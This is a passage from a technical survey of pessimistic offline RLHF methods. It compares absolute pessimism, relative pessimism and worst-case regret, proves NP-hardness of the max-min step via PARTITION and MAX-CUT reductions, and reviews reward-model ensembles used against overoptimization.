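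A two-dimensional example shows that the choice of penalty can change the policy. Let the first feature measure correctness and the second measure length relative to a baseline response, which has features (0, 0), so v = 0. The feature difference is (1, 0.2) in half the logged pairs and (1, −0.2) in the other half. S is then diagonal with entries 1 and 0.04, and its inverse has entries 1 and 25. Take θ̂ = (1, 0), R = 0.2 and λ = 0. There are two equally likely prompts. Response A is fully correct but one unit too long on the first prompt, (1, 1), and one unit too short on the second, (1, −1). Response B is half correct and has the baseline length on both prompts, (0.5, 0).

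| Policy | Estimated value | Score, averaged penalty | Score, per-response penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on both prompts | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| A on one, B on the other | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| B on both prompts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The learner chooses B on both prompts under the per-response penalty and A on both under the averaged penalty. The lengths of the two A responses cancel in the average, so the value of that policy doesn't depend on what people think of length. The per-response penalty counts the uncertainty about length on each prompt separately.

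The stricter, per-response penalty also gives a guarantee for each prompt separately, while the averaged penalty gives one only for the mean over prompts. Suppose the true weight on length is −1, which places θ* on the edge of the ellipsoid. Response A then earns 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The average is still 1, but B would have been better for the person who sent the first prompt.

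Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, study the same distinction for data with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. They tighten an earlier guarantee for maximizing the worst-case value over an ellipsoid, replacing the average of the norms with the norm of the average. They also change the shape of the set by measuring A^(1/2)(θ − θ̂) in the ℓp norm, so the penalty uses the ℓq norm of A^(−1/2)u, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = ∞, the set is a box in these coordinates, and the penalty adds up absolute values. When every prompt–response pair has its own feature, nothing cancels in this sum, so the per-response penalty is exact and the rule becomes the ordinary lower confidence bound for each prompt. Li and colleagues prove that the box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors.

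### Bounded rewards and learned features

*Iterative Data Smoothing* gives two conditions under which the loss of pessimistic MLE goes to zero in a bandit. The probability that a comparison includes the best response must be at least some constant, and the estimated rewards must stay below a fixed bound. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues warn that rewards from a neural network may have no such bound, in which case γ is zero and R is infinite.

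Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, note that practitioners can enforce a bound by normalizing or clipping the learned features. The bound must still be wide enough to include the true reward, and widening it increases 1/γ and therefore R.

Even with fixed features, the theoretical radius is large for a language model. Lee and colleagues give 4,096 as the size of the last layer in InstructGPT's reward model. With that many features, 100,000 comparisons, gaps of at most 5 and c = 1, R is about 30, several times the largest possible gap. Reducing R to 1 would take about 93 million comparisons.

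The formula no longer applies once training also changes φ, because the rewards that fit the data need not form an ellipsoid in the network's parameters, and a policy's value is no longer linear in those parameters. Two networks can also fit the comparisons equally well with different features, and each then has its own S and widths. Last-layer methods can still use the formula because they fix φ after training, but their ellipsoid leaves out the uncertainty about φ.

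In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues try to extend the radius to nonlinear rewards. They replace the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters, taken at θ*, which the learner doesn't know. If g bounds the length of this gradient and h bounds the second derivative, R² gains the extra term (h/γ + ghB)B². This term is zero for linear rewards, but for nonlinear rewards it doesn't shrink as the learner gets more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a radius that shrinks to zero exists for nonlinear rewards, and how to build valid bounds when φ changes slowly during fine-tuning.

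Lee and colleagues solve a restricted version of the problem, in which the learner finds a useful subspace of fixed features. Their reward is aᵀΘφ(x,y), where a describes the annotator and Θ is a matrix of low rank k. They estimate the subspace from one part of the data, then fit the weights and build the ellipsoid from the other part. The projected features count as fixed because the second part was not used to estimate the subspace. With 20 annotator features, 4,096 response features and k = 3, the number of weights falls from 81,920 to 12,339. In simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of varied preferences, their policy lost less reward than both the greedy policy and pessimistic MLE without the rank restriction. However, their guarantee assumes a starting estimate close to the true Θ, and the ellipsoid's radius must include the error in the estimated subspace.

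## Absolute and relative pessimism

FREEHAND and pessimistic MLE both subtract a baseline policy's average reward before they take the worst case. When the data contain numerical rewards, pessimism doesn't need this step. The learner can maximize either a policy's worst-case value or its worst-case improvement over a baseline:

absolute pessimism: max over π of min over r of J(r,π)

relative pessimism: max over π of min over r of ( J(r,π) − J(r,π_base) )

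The baseline's KL penalty is the same for every r and π, so subtracting J(r,π_base) leads to the same choice of policy as subtracting only the baseline's average reward. The absolute and relative objectives can lead to different policies because they use different worst cases. Under absolute pessimism, the worst case is a reward function under which π earns little, even if every other policy would too, while under relative pessimism it is one under which π does badly compared with the baseline.

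### Robust policy improvement

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces relative pessimism for problems in which the learner observes a reward at every step. The baseline is the behavior policy μ, which collected the data. The paper proves robust policy improvement, meaning that the learned policy is never worse than μ, whatever weight the method gives to agreement with the data.

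The method uses a critic f(s,a) to estimate Q^π(s,a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The critic's estimate of the improvement over μ is

D(π,f) = E_μ[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ],

where f(s,π) averages f over the actions of π, and a is the action that μ took. A second quantity, B(π,f), is the average squared Bellman error, which measures how far f contradicts the logged rewards and transitions. It is never negative, and it is zero for the true Q^π. For each policy, the critic f_π minimizes D(π,f) + w·B(π,f), where w ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. The learner then picks the policy π̂ with the highest D(π,f_π), which in practice means alternating updates of policy and critic.

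The proof starts from a standard identity: D(π,Q^π) equals the true improvement J(π) − J(μ) times a positive constant k, which depends only on how much the task discounts future rewards. Therefore

k·(J(π) − J(μ)) = D(π,Q^π) + w·B(π,Q^π) ≥ D(π,f_π) + w·B(π,f_π) ≥ D(π,f_π).

The equality uses B(π,Q^π) = 0. The first inequality holds because f_π is the minimizer, and the second because w·B is never negative. So D(π,f_π) is a lower bound on the true improvement. For μ, D(μ,f) is zero for every f, since μ's actions and the logged actions have the same distribution. The score of π̂ is at least that of μ, which is zero, so J(π̂) ≥ J(μ).

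The argument works for every w, provided that the critic class contains Q^π for every candidate policy, the policy class contains μ, and the learner solves the problem exactly with unlimited data. With N logged transitions, π̂ can perform worse than μ by the sum of a term of order 1/√N, a term proportional to w/N, and the optimizer's error. The weight w can therefore grow with the dataset, as long as it grows more slowly than N.

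At w = 0, the rewards have no effect on the critic. If the critic can represent enough functions, the only policy that never scores below zero is one that behaves like μ, so the method reduces to imitation. The corresponding absolute method fails at w = 0 because the critic can give every policy the lowest possible value. Even with a sensible weight, absolute pessimism has no counterpart to D(μ,f) = 0. The worst-case value of μ may be far below its true value, so a policy with a higher worst-case value than μ can have a lower true value.

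Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot-control tasks, and tuned the weight w separately for each. The relative version scored higher on 17 of 24 datasets. On a dataset that mixes medium and expert data for a running robot, the behavior policy scored 64, the relative version 95 and the absolute version 40. In a separate test on a hopping robot, the relative version beat the behavior policy for values of w from 0.01 to 10.

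On the eight datasets built from human demonstrations, however, neither version matched the behavior policy μ. In a pen-twirling task, μ scored 208 and the relative version scored 53. Cheng and colleagues suspect that μ lay outside the policy class, because people may act on what happened earlier while the learned policies saw only the current state. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) later extended robust improvement to arbitrary reference policies, again over a broad range of penalty weights.

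### Why comparisons require a baseline

Comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward, and absolute pessimism depends on it. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and two candidate rewards, written as (reward of A, reward of B):

r₁ = (1, 0.6) and r₂ = (0, 0.3).

If the policy gives A with probability p, its value is 0.6 + 0.4p under r₁ and 0.3 − 0.3p under r₂. The second value is always lower, and it is highest at p = 0, so absolute pessimism picks B. Adding 0.7 to both entries of r₂ gives (0.7, 1.0), which predicts the same choices in every comparison, but the value under this new reward is 1 − 0.3p. The smaller of the two values is now highest at p = 4/7, where they are equal.

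With baseline A, the policy's improvement over the baseline is −0.4(1 − p) under r₁ and 0.3(1 − p) under r₂. Relative pessimism maximizes the smaller of the two, which gives p = 1. With baseline B, the improvements are 0.4p and −0.3p, and the same rule gives p = 0. The shift cancels in both cases because it applies equally to the policy and the baseline.

| Objective | r₂ = (0, 0.3) | r₂ = (0.7, 1.0) |
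|---|---|---|
| Absolute | B | A with probability 4/7 |
| Relative to A | A | A |
| Relative to B | B | B |

If r₁ is the true reward, absolute pessimism with the original r₂ earns 0.6, although always giving A would earn 1. Relative pessimism with baseline A can't earn less than 1 in this case, because it leaves the baseline only for a policy that does at least as well under every reward in the set. Here A is better under r₁ and B is better under r₂, so the learner keeps any baseline it starts from, including a mixture of A and B.

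Bounding the rewards implicitly sets a baseline. Suppose all rewards must lie between 0 and 5 and the set includes every shift within these bounds. The worst case then shifts each reward down until its worst response has reward 0, which turns r₁ into (0.4, 0) and leaves r₂ at (0, 0.3). Absolute pessimism now picks A with probability 3/7, in effect measuring each reward from its own worst response. Fixing one response's reward at zero, another common convention, uses that response as the baseline. When the unknown constant varies with the prompt, the baseline and the policy must be evaluated on the same prompts for the constants to cancel.

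Zhan and colleagues call the similarity between FREEHAND and the method of Cheng and colleagues superficial because the two subtract a baseline for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues could have used absolute values but chose relative ones for robustness. In FREEHAND, the confidence set limits only differences between rewards, so the objective needs a baseline. FREEHAND still has the same protection against falling below its baseline, under the conditions given earlier.

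A version with a likelihood penalty gets nearly the same protection. Suppose the learner maximizes the minimum over r of α·V(π,r) + ℓ(r), where V is again the value relative to the baseline and a larger α means more pessimism. For the baseline itself V is zero, so the minimum is ℓ(r̂). The chosen policy must do at least as well, and r* is one of the rewards in the minimum, so

α·V(π̂,r*) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r*) ≥ −log(M/δ)

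with probability at least 1 − δ, for a class of M reward functions. With a million functions and δ = 0.05, the policy can fall below the baseline by at most about 17/α. More pessimism tightens this limit. As α approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary RLHF and the protection disappears.

### Choosing the baseline

The guarantee of no harm is stronger when the baseline is better. In the earlier three-response example, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the responses in the dataset have an average true reward of 0.50. The winners of the comparisons average 0.73 and the losers 0.27, so using the winners as the baseline raises the minimum reward the learner is guaranteed.

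Using the reference model as the baseline protects against training that makes the model worse than it was before. A KL penalty strengthens this guarantee. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so J(r*,π̂) ≥ J(r*,π_ref) means that the true average reward of π̂ exceeds that of π_ref by at least β · E[KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)]. Developers can also sample as many reference responses as they need to estimate the baseline term. However, other models often wrote the responses in the comparison data. The data may then contain little information about the reference model's responses, which raises the coverage coefficient C and makes it harder to compete with better policies.

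The data distribution avoids this problem because the comparisons cover it by construction. But it may set a low floor if some of the models that wrote the responses were poor.

The preferred responses are a higher baseline whenever annotators choose better than at random. The data cover them almost as well, because a response can be at most twice as common among them as in the whole dataset. But the policy class is less likely to contain their distribution, because annotators selected them and no single model generated them. A trained policy may only approximate that distribution. The KL penalty also weakens the guarantee on true reward, by up to β times the KL divergence of that distribution from π_ref.

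*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative objective for language models and treats several choices of baseline responses as largely interchangeable. Its formulation takes them from the reference policy, which it assumes generated both responses in every pair. The practical algorithm uses the winners instead, and the experiments average over the winner and the loser. The paper also accepts using the losers alone. Under its assumption, averaging the reward over both responses gives an unbiased estimate of the reference policy's reward. The winners alone set a higher baseline and the losers a lower one, so these choices give different guarantees.

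### Worst-case regret

A third criterion compares the policy with the best policy for each candidate reward, instead of with one fixed baseline. The regret of π under r is the difference between the highest value any policy could achieve under r and the value of π. The learner minimizes the largest regret over the set:

min over π of max over r of ( J*(r) − J(r,π) ).

Adding a constant to r raises both terms of the regret equally, so regret needs no separate baseline. In the example with A and B, the regrets are 0.4(1 − p) under r₁ and 0.3p under r₂. The larger of the two is minimized at p = 4/7, both before and after the shift. Absolute pessimism gave the same answer after the shift because both rewards then had a best value of 1, so regret was 1 minus the value, and maximizing the worst-case value also minimized the worst-case regret.

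With a KL penalty, the formula for J from the first section gives J*(r) − J(r,π) = β · E[KL(π ‖ π_r)]. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore means minimizing the policy's largest expected KL divergence from the optimal policies for the plausible reward functions.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that RLHF should use worst-case regret because worst-case value is too conservative. It builds on *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025), which makes the same case for decisions under uncertainty in general. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Wang and colleagues consider all distributions over reward functions within a given distance of the learned reward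 r̂. Since only the mean reward affects a policy's value, this set reduces to a ball around r̂. Their algorithm allows the absolute errors over all responses to a prompt to sum to at most a budget b.

Write π_i and r̂_i for the probability and estimated reward of response i. The two criteria then have simple formulas:

worst-case value = Σ_i π_i r̂_i − b · max_i π_i

worst-case regret = b + max_i (r̂_i − b·π_i) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i

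The most damaging error for worst-case value lowers the reward of the policy's most probable response, while for regret it raises the reward of a response that the policy gives too rarely. With estimated rewards of 1 and 0.6 and b = 0.5, maximizing worst-case value gives each response probability one half. Minimizing worst-case regret gives the first response probability 0.9, because regret still depends on which response has the higher estimate. As b grows further, both policies approach the uniform distribution over all responses, whereas relative pessimism reverts to its baseline.

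Wang and colleagues prove that if r̂ ranks all the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. This condition removes most of the problem, since a learner with a correct ranking could pick the response with the highest estimate and do better than either policy. The result also depends on the shape of the ball. If b limits the error on each response separately, every policy's worst-case value is exactly b below its estimated value, so absolute pessimism maximizes the estimated reward. Minimizing regret still spreads probability over several responses, so it earns less true reward when the ranking is correct.

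The two objectives also have different coverage requirements. The bound for worst-case value depends on how much probability the best policy assigns to rarely covered responses. The regret bound depends on differences between policies, so any probability that the policies share on a response cancels. But these differences involve every policy that is best under some reward in the confidence set, so covering one good policy is no longer enough.

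In the three-response example with slack ζ = 3, relative pessimism with response 2 as its baseline chose response 1, which has a true reward of 1. The same confidence set allows response 3 to be anywhere from 2.97 worse than response 1 to about 4.17 better. A learner that minimizes worst-case regret gives response 3 a probability of 0.58, in case it really is that much better. Because of one lucky comparison, the average true reward drops to 0.42.

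In training, Wang and colleagues turn the regret criterion into a bonus for responses with high estimated reward and low probability under the policy. An overrated rare response fits this description too. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward and scored it with a larger "gold" reward model, over five random seeds. They compared each method at its best point during training:

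| Method | Highest gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed bonus and budget that grows with KL | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a variant of PPO without a separate value model | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Both regret methods beat worst-case value by a wide margin, but only the more elaborate one beat ordinary PPO. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, but not to update the policy. Four other methods against overoptimization, including two based on reward ensembles, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00, also below ordinary PPO. The experiments didn't test relative pessimism, so the poor score for worst-case value doesn't apply to FREEHAND's objective.

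## Why the exact problem is hard to compute

Zhan and colleagues say that FREEHAND's max-min step is computationally hard in general, but they give neither a proof nor a reference. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty in practice. Ji and colleagues say it is well known that confidence regions for general reward classes are difficult to find, but they don't cite a proof either.

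The usual way to show that a problem is hard to compute is to prove that it is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the input size could be used to solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for those problems. Whether the max-min problem is NP-hard depends on which policies the learner may choose and on the structure of the reward class.

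### Randomized and deterministic policies

Suppose the confidence set is an explicit list of M rewards r₁, …, r_M, there are few enough responses to enumerate, and β = 0. Let b_j be the baseline's average reward under r_j. The learner then solves

maximize t subject to Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) · r_j(x,y) − b_j ≥ t for every j,

where the probabilities π(y|x) are nonnegative and sum to one for each prompt. The unknowns are t and the probabilities, and all of them enter linearly. This is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. A KL penalty makes it a convex program, which is also tractable.

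If the policy must give one fixed response to each prompt, the problem is NP-hard even with only two rewards. This can be shown by a reduction from PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether positive integers a₁, …, a_n can be split into two groups with equal sums. The reduction uses n equally likely prompts with two responses each. On prompt i, one response has reward a_i under r₁ and 0 under r₂, and the other has reward 0 under r₁ and a_i under r₂. If annotators' choices split evenly on every prompt, both rewards fit the data equally well, so both belong in the confidence set.

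Let G be the set of prompts on which the policy gives the response that r₁ favors. The policy's average reward under r₁ is the sum of a_i over G, divided by n. Its average under r₂ is the same sum taken over the remaining prompts. If the integers a_i add up to 2A, the smaller average is at most A/n, and it equals A/n only when the two groups have equal sums. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore solves PARTITION. A randomized policy can always reach A/n by choosing each response with probability 1/2 on every prompt. Using this randomized policy as the baseline subtracts A/n from both averages and leaves the argument unchanged.

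PARTITION is hard only when the integers are large, because dynamic programming solves it quickly for small ones. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves a stronger result with a longer list of rewards. In terms of prompts and responses, the construction has n responses that each earn 1 on every prompt, except that one of them, unknown to the learner, may earn 0 on all prompts. The best possible worst-case value is 1 − 1/n. A deterministic policy reaches it only by dividing the prompts into n groups of equal total probability, which is hard even when the numbers involved are small. For this construction, an algorithm can always achieve nearly a fifth of the best deterministic worst-case value. For tasks with more steps, the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed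 fraction of that value unless P = NP.

This does not show that FREEHAND is hard, because Zhan and colleagues allow randomized policies and language models sample their responses. Even for deterministic policies, the difficulty matters little when there are many prompts and few rewards. The linear program has one constraint for each prompt and one for each of the M rewards, so it always has an optimal solution that randomizes on at most M − 1 prompts. With 10 rewards between 0 and 5 and 10,000 equally likely prompts, choosing a single response for each of those 9 prompts lowers the objective by at most 0.0045.

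### The worst reward in a neural class

For a fixed policy, the value relative to the baseline is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is linear in r. The negative log-likelihood ℓ is convex in the rewards. If the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it, then the confidence set is convex and finding the worst reward is a convex problem. Neural networks of a fixed size usually don't form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks may require a larger one.

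A nonconvex problem can still be easy to solve. For example, a tiny network with two weights might output the reward w₁w₂φ(y). If the data require w₁w₂ to be close to 1, the allowed weights form two separate regions, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. But the reward depends on the weights only through their product, so finding its worst value is trivial.

For larger networks, a reduction from another textbook problem does prove hardness. MAX-CUT starts from a graph with m edges and asks whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that at least K edges run between the groups. Take a single prompt with two responses, A and B. Response A is the baseline and has reward 0. Response B has m parts, one for each edge (i,j), and the network scores all of them with the same weights w, each between 0 and 1:

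r_w(B) = c − (1/m) · Σ |w_i − w_j|, summed over the edges.

Each absolute value is the sum of two rectified linear units, max(0, w_i − w_j) and max(0, w_j − w_i), so this is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Suppose the logged comparisons contain no information about w, so every w is in the confidence set.

The sum is convex in w, so it is largest at a corner of the permitted region, where every weight is 0 or 1. These weights split the nodes into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. The worst-case reward of B is c minus the size of the largest cut divided by m. The exact learner chooses B if this number is positive and A if it is negative. With c = (K − ½)/m, it chooses A exactly when a cut of at least K edges exists, so computing its choice solves the decision version of MAX-CUT.

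Randomizing doesn't make the problem easier, because the policy's worst-case value is proportional to the probability of B. A KL penalty doesn't make it easier either, because the best policy gives B more often than the reference policy exactly when the worst-case reward of B is positive. So the statement by Zhan and colleagues is true for neural reward classes, even with one prompt and two responses. But the reduction uses specially constructed networks, so it doesn't show how hard the search is for reward models trained on real comparisons.

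Finding the worst reward is closely related to agnostic learning, which means finding the function in a class that agrees with as many given labels as possible, even if none agrees with all of them. Suppose each prompt x has two responses. The first earns h(x), which is 0 or 1, and the second always earns 0. The baseline picks between them with equal probability, and the policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. The policy's value relative to the baseline is lowest when h(x) is 0 wherever the policy gives the first response and 1 wherever it gives the second. With n prompts, each prompt where h(x) differs from these values raises the policy's relative value by 1/(2n), so the worst h is the best fit to labels determined by the policy. If h must be a linear threshold function, finding the best fit to arbitrary labels is a classical NP-hard problem.

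Maximum likelihood over neural networks can also be hard in the worst case, but there one usually assumes that a reward in the class generated the data. No similar assumption holds for the labels that a policy determines, which change whenever the policy does.

### A new search for every policy

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward once, but a max-min learner must find the worst reward again for each policy it considers. Ren and Xie's guarantee in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* assumes that their algorithm can find an exact joint minimum over reward functions and value functions in every round. Their bound includes an optimization error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. To make this error negligible, they use at least as many rounds as there are trajectories, so 100,000 trajectories require at least 100,000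 exact minimizations.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) reduces the number of searches by building up a short list of rewards. The paper studies worst-case regret in a known environment, but the same scheme works for worst-case value. A linear program finds the best policy against the current list, and a search then finds the reward under which this policy does worst. If the policy does worse under that reward than under every reward on the list, the reward is added and the process repeats. In the paper's experiments, a few rewards were usually enough. Nearly all the computing time went into the searches, each of which needed an integer variable for every state and action.

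A local search takes less compute than an exact one, but it can miss the worst reward in the confidence set. It then overstates the chosen policy's worst-case value, and the guarantee weakens by the size of that error. Picking the policy with the highest reported value also favors policies for which the search misses the worst reward by a wide margin, just as maximizing an estimated reward favors overrated responses. If the search never moves away from r̂, the method is ordinary RLHF.

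As a small example of the MAX-CUT construction, let the graph be the corners and edges of a cube, with 8 nodes and 12 edges, and let c = 0.75. One way of splitting the corners into two groups puts 8 edges between the groups, with two of each corner's three neighbors in the other group. Any small change to these weights lowers the sum, so a local search that reaches this point stops and returns a worst-case reward of about 0.08 for B, and the learner chooses B. But if neighboring corners always go into different groups, all 12 edges run between the groups and the reward of B is −0.25. If those weights are the true ones, the learned policy is worse than the baseline, which exact pessimism would have prevented.

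This failure doesn't show up in the training log. The reward the search found fits the data, and the reported worst case is positive. Restarting the search from other weights may find a worse reward, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Regan and Boutilier face the same one-sided error when they solve an easier version of their search. The reward it returns is always permitted, so any error understates a policy's worst-case regret. The procedure is also no longer guaranteed to converge. Regan and Boutilier report that the rewards the easier search found were close to the worst in practice.

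Errors in fitting r̂ are much less dangerous. If training stops at a reward r̃ that fits slightly worse than r̂, the learner caps ℓ at ℓ(r̃) + ζ instead of ℓ(r̂) + ζ. This only enlarges the slack slightly, so the lower bound remains valid.

### Too many responses to enumerate

The linear program has one variable for each prompt-response pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10^470 possible 100-token responses, so the program is too large to write down.

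Sampling can estimate a policy's value under a given reward, however many responses are possible. The average over n samples has a standard error of at most r_max/(2√n). Finding the best policy is harder, even when the reward is known. Suppose each response is a string of zeros and ones that sets m variables to false or true, and the reward is the fraction of a list of logical conditions that the string satisfies. A network can compute this reward easily, but deciding whether some response has a reward of 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. This difficulty is already present in ordinary RLHF with β = 0, and it remains in the pessimistic problem.

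With a KL penalty, the difficulty depends on the ratio r_max/β. The learner can sample exactly from the best policy π_r by drawing responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β). This takes at most exp(r_max/β) draws on average, regardless of the number of possible responses. For rewards between 0 and 5, this bound is about 150 draws at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.5, and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1.

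Ji and colleagues point out that language models can't compute such exponential weights exactly. The theoretical version of their algorithm multiplies the policy's probabilities by a new exponential factor in every round. If the learner used rejection sampling from the starting policy, the bound on the number of draws after ten rounds would be the one-round bound raised to the tenth power.

### Uncertain environments and regret

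Robust Markov decision processes model planning when the learner knows only that the rewards or transitions lie in some set. Hardness results for these problems are easy to misapply to FREEHAND because they depend on what is uncertain and what the learner optimizes. The table assumes randomized policies and few enough states and actions to enumerate.

| What is uncertain | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
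|---|---|---|
| Rewards, finite list | Linear program | Linear program |
| Rewards, convex set | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Transitions, separate set for each state | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Transitions, general set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A policy's value is the sum of the rewards of all states and actions, each weighted by how often the policy visits it. The value is therefore linear in the rewards, but errors in the transition probabilities multiply along a trajectory. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) study a model where only a limited number of states can deviate from their estimated parameters. They show that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard if transitions are uncertain, even when each state's parameters lie on a line segment and the policy may randomize. The problem takes polynomial time if only rewards are uncertain and one can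 minimize a linear function over each state's set.

When transitions are uncertain, the main tractable case is a rectangular set, in which the worst case for each state is independent of the others. Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that robust planning is strongly NP-hard for general sets, and gave a polynomial-time method for sets that are rectangular by state. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that if the rewards can be arbitrary, the only tractable sets are those that are rectangular by state or by state and action.

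These results don't show that the main version of FREEHAND is hard to compute, because it assumes known transitions. They are relevant to the version that also learns the transitions. Its confidence set constrains the total likelihood of the logged data, so a poor fit in one state leaves less room for error in the others, which makes the set non-rectangular. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often non-rectangular.

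Worst-case regret is harder to compute than worst-case value because it includes J*(r), the value of the best policy for r. With β = 0, J*(r) is the maximum of many linear functions of r, so finding the reward with the largest regret means maximizing a convex function, which may have many local maxima. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard when the rewards are unknown. A finite list of rewards avoids this difficulty, because the learner can compute each J*(r_j) in advance and use it as a constant in the linear program.

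The problem is hard even for a finite list of environments when their transitions differ. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves this by using one environment for each clause of a logical formula. The policy assigns true or false to each variable, and its regret is zero in every environment only if the assignment satisfies every clause. For rectangular sets, *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard even when each uncertain transition has just two possible outcomes, independent of all the others.

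### Cases with an exact solution

If the reward class is convex and the learner can enumerate the responses, the whole max-min problem is tractable. The worst-case value is a minimum of linear functions of the policy, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. Mannor and colleagues reduce their version with uncertain rewards to a linear program for polyhedral sets and to a standard convex program for ellipsoids.

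When rewards are linear in fixed features, the worst reward is easy to find even if there are too many responses to enumerate. The minimum over the ellipsoid has the closed form given earlier, and finding the minimum over the likelihood-based set is a convex problem with one unknown per feature. The learner can estimate the policy's average features from sampled responses. It still has to find a good policy, but it no longer risks missing the worst reward.

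The problem can also be solved exactly for neural rewards if the developer limits both the rewards and the responses. Suppose a developer trains 10 reward models and samples 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the policy only decides how often to give each sampled response. The linear program has 16,001 unknowns, which is small for a standard solver, and finding the worst reward for a policy means comparing 10 numbers. The solution is exact for these 10 models, but its worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's true value only if at least one model assigns the policy a value no higher than its value under r*.

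## Replacing the confidence set with one that can be searched

Some methods make the search tractable by replacing the confidence set with an ensemble, a few separately trained reward models. Others keep infinitely many rewards, either in an ellipsoid around the last layer of one reward model or as a probability distribution over each response's reward. All of these make the inner minimum easy to compute, but the smaller set may leave out the rewards on which the guarantee depends.

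### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained k reward models r₁, …, r_k and compared three ways of scoring a response:

mean: (1/k) · Σᵢ rᵢ(x,y)

worst case: minᵢ rᵢ(x,y)

variance-penalized: mean − λ · (variance of rᵢ(x,y) across the members)

They then optimized the policy against the combined score, as in ordinary RLHF. The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member that badly overrates a response can still raise that response's combined score.

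The worst-case rule differs from FREEHAND's objective in two ways. First, it takes the minimum separately for each response, which makes it more pessimistic, like the per-response penalty for linear rewards. Second, it compares absolute scores, so its choice can depend on the constants that comparisons leave undetermined. In the earlier example with two rewards for responses A and B, B has the higher minimum, but adding 0.7 to the second reward gives A the higher minimum. The variance has the same problem, since the shift makes the members' scores vary more for B than for A. Developers therefore have to subtract a baseline from each member's scores first.

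In the experiments, the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the ensemble members between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same comparisons and differing only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

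For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean rule overoptimized but the two pessimistic rules did not. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a KL weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did worse.

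These results are from 2023 and used small models. In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, two ensemble methods had lower peak scores than ordinary PPO. The two findings may be compatible, because Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of training, when a policy trained on a single reward model may already have declined, while Wang and colleagues compared each method at its best point.

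### Distilling an ensemble into a policy

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take the worst case over the whole policy and subtract the reference policy's reward, which removes the unknown constants:

max over π of minᵢ ( J(rᵢ,π) − E_ref[rᵢ(x,y)] ).

They avoid reinforcement learning by training the policy to reproduce the reward model's gaps between responses. For a reward r, write h(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward from DPO. The distillation loss is

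L(r,π) = E[ ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − h(x,y₁) + h(x,y₂) )² ].

If the pairs cover every response, this loss is zero only at π_r, the best policy for r. The pairs need no preference labels.

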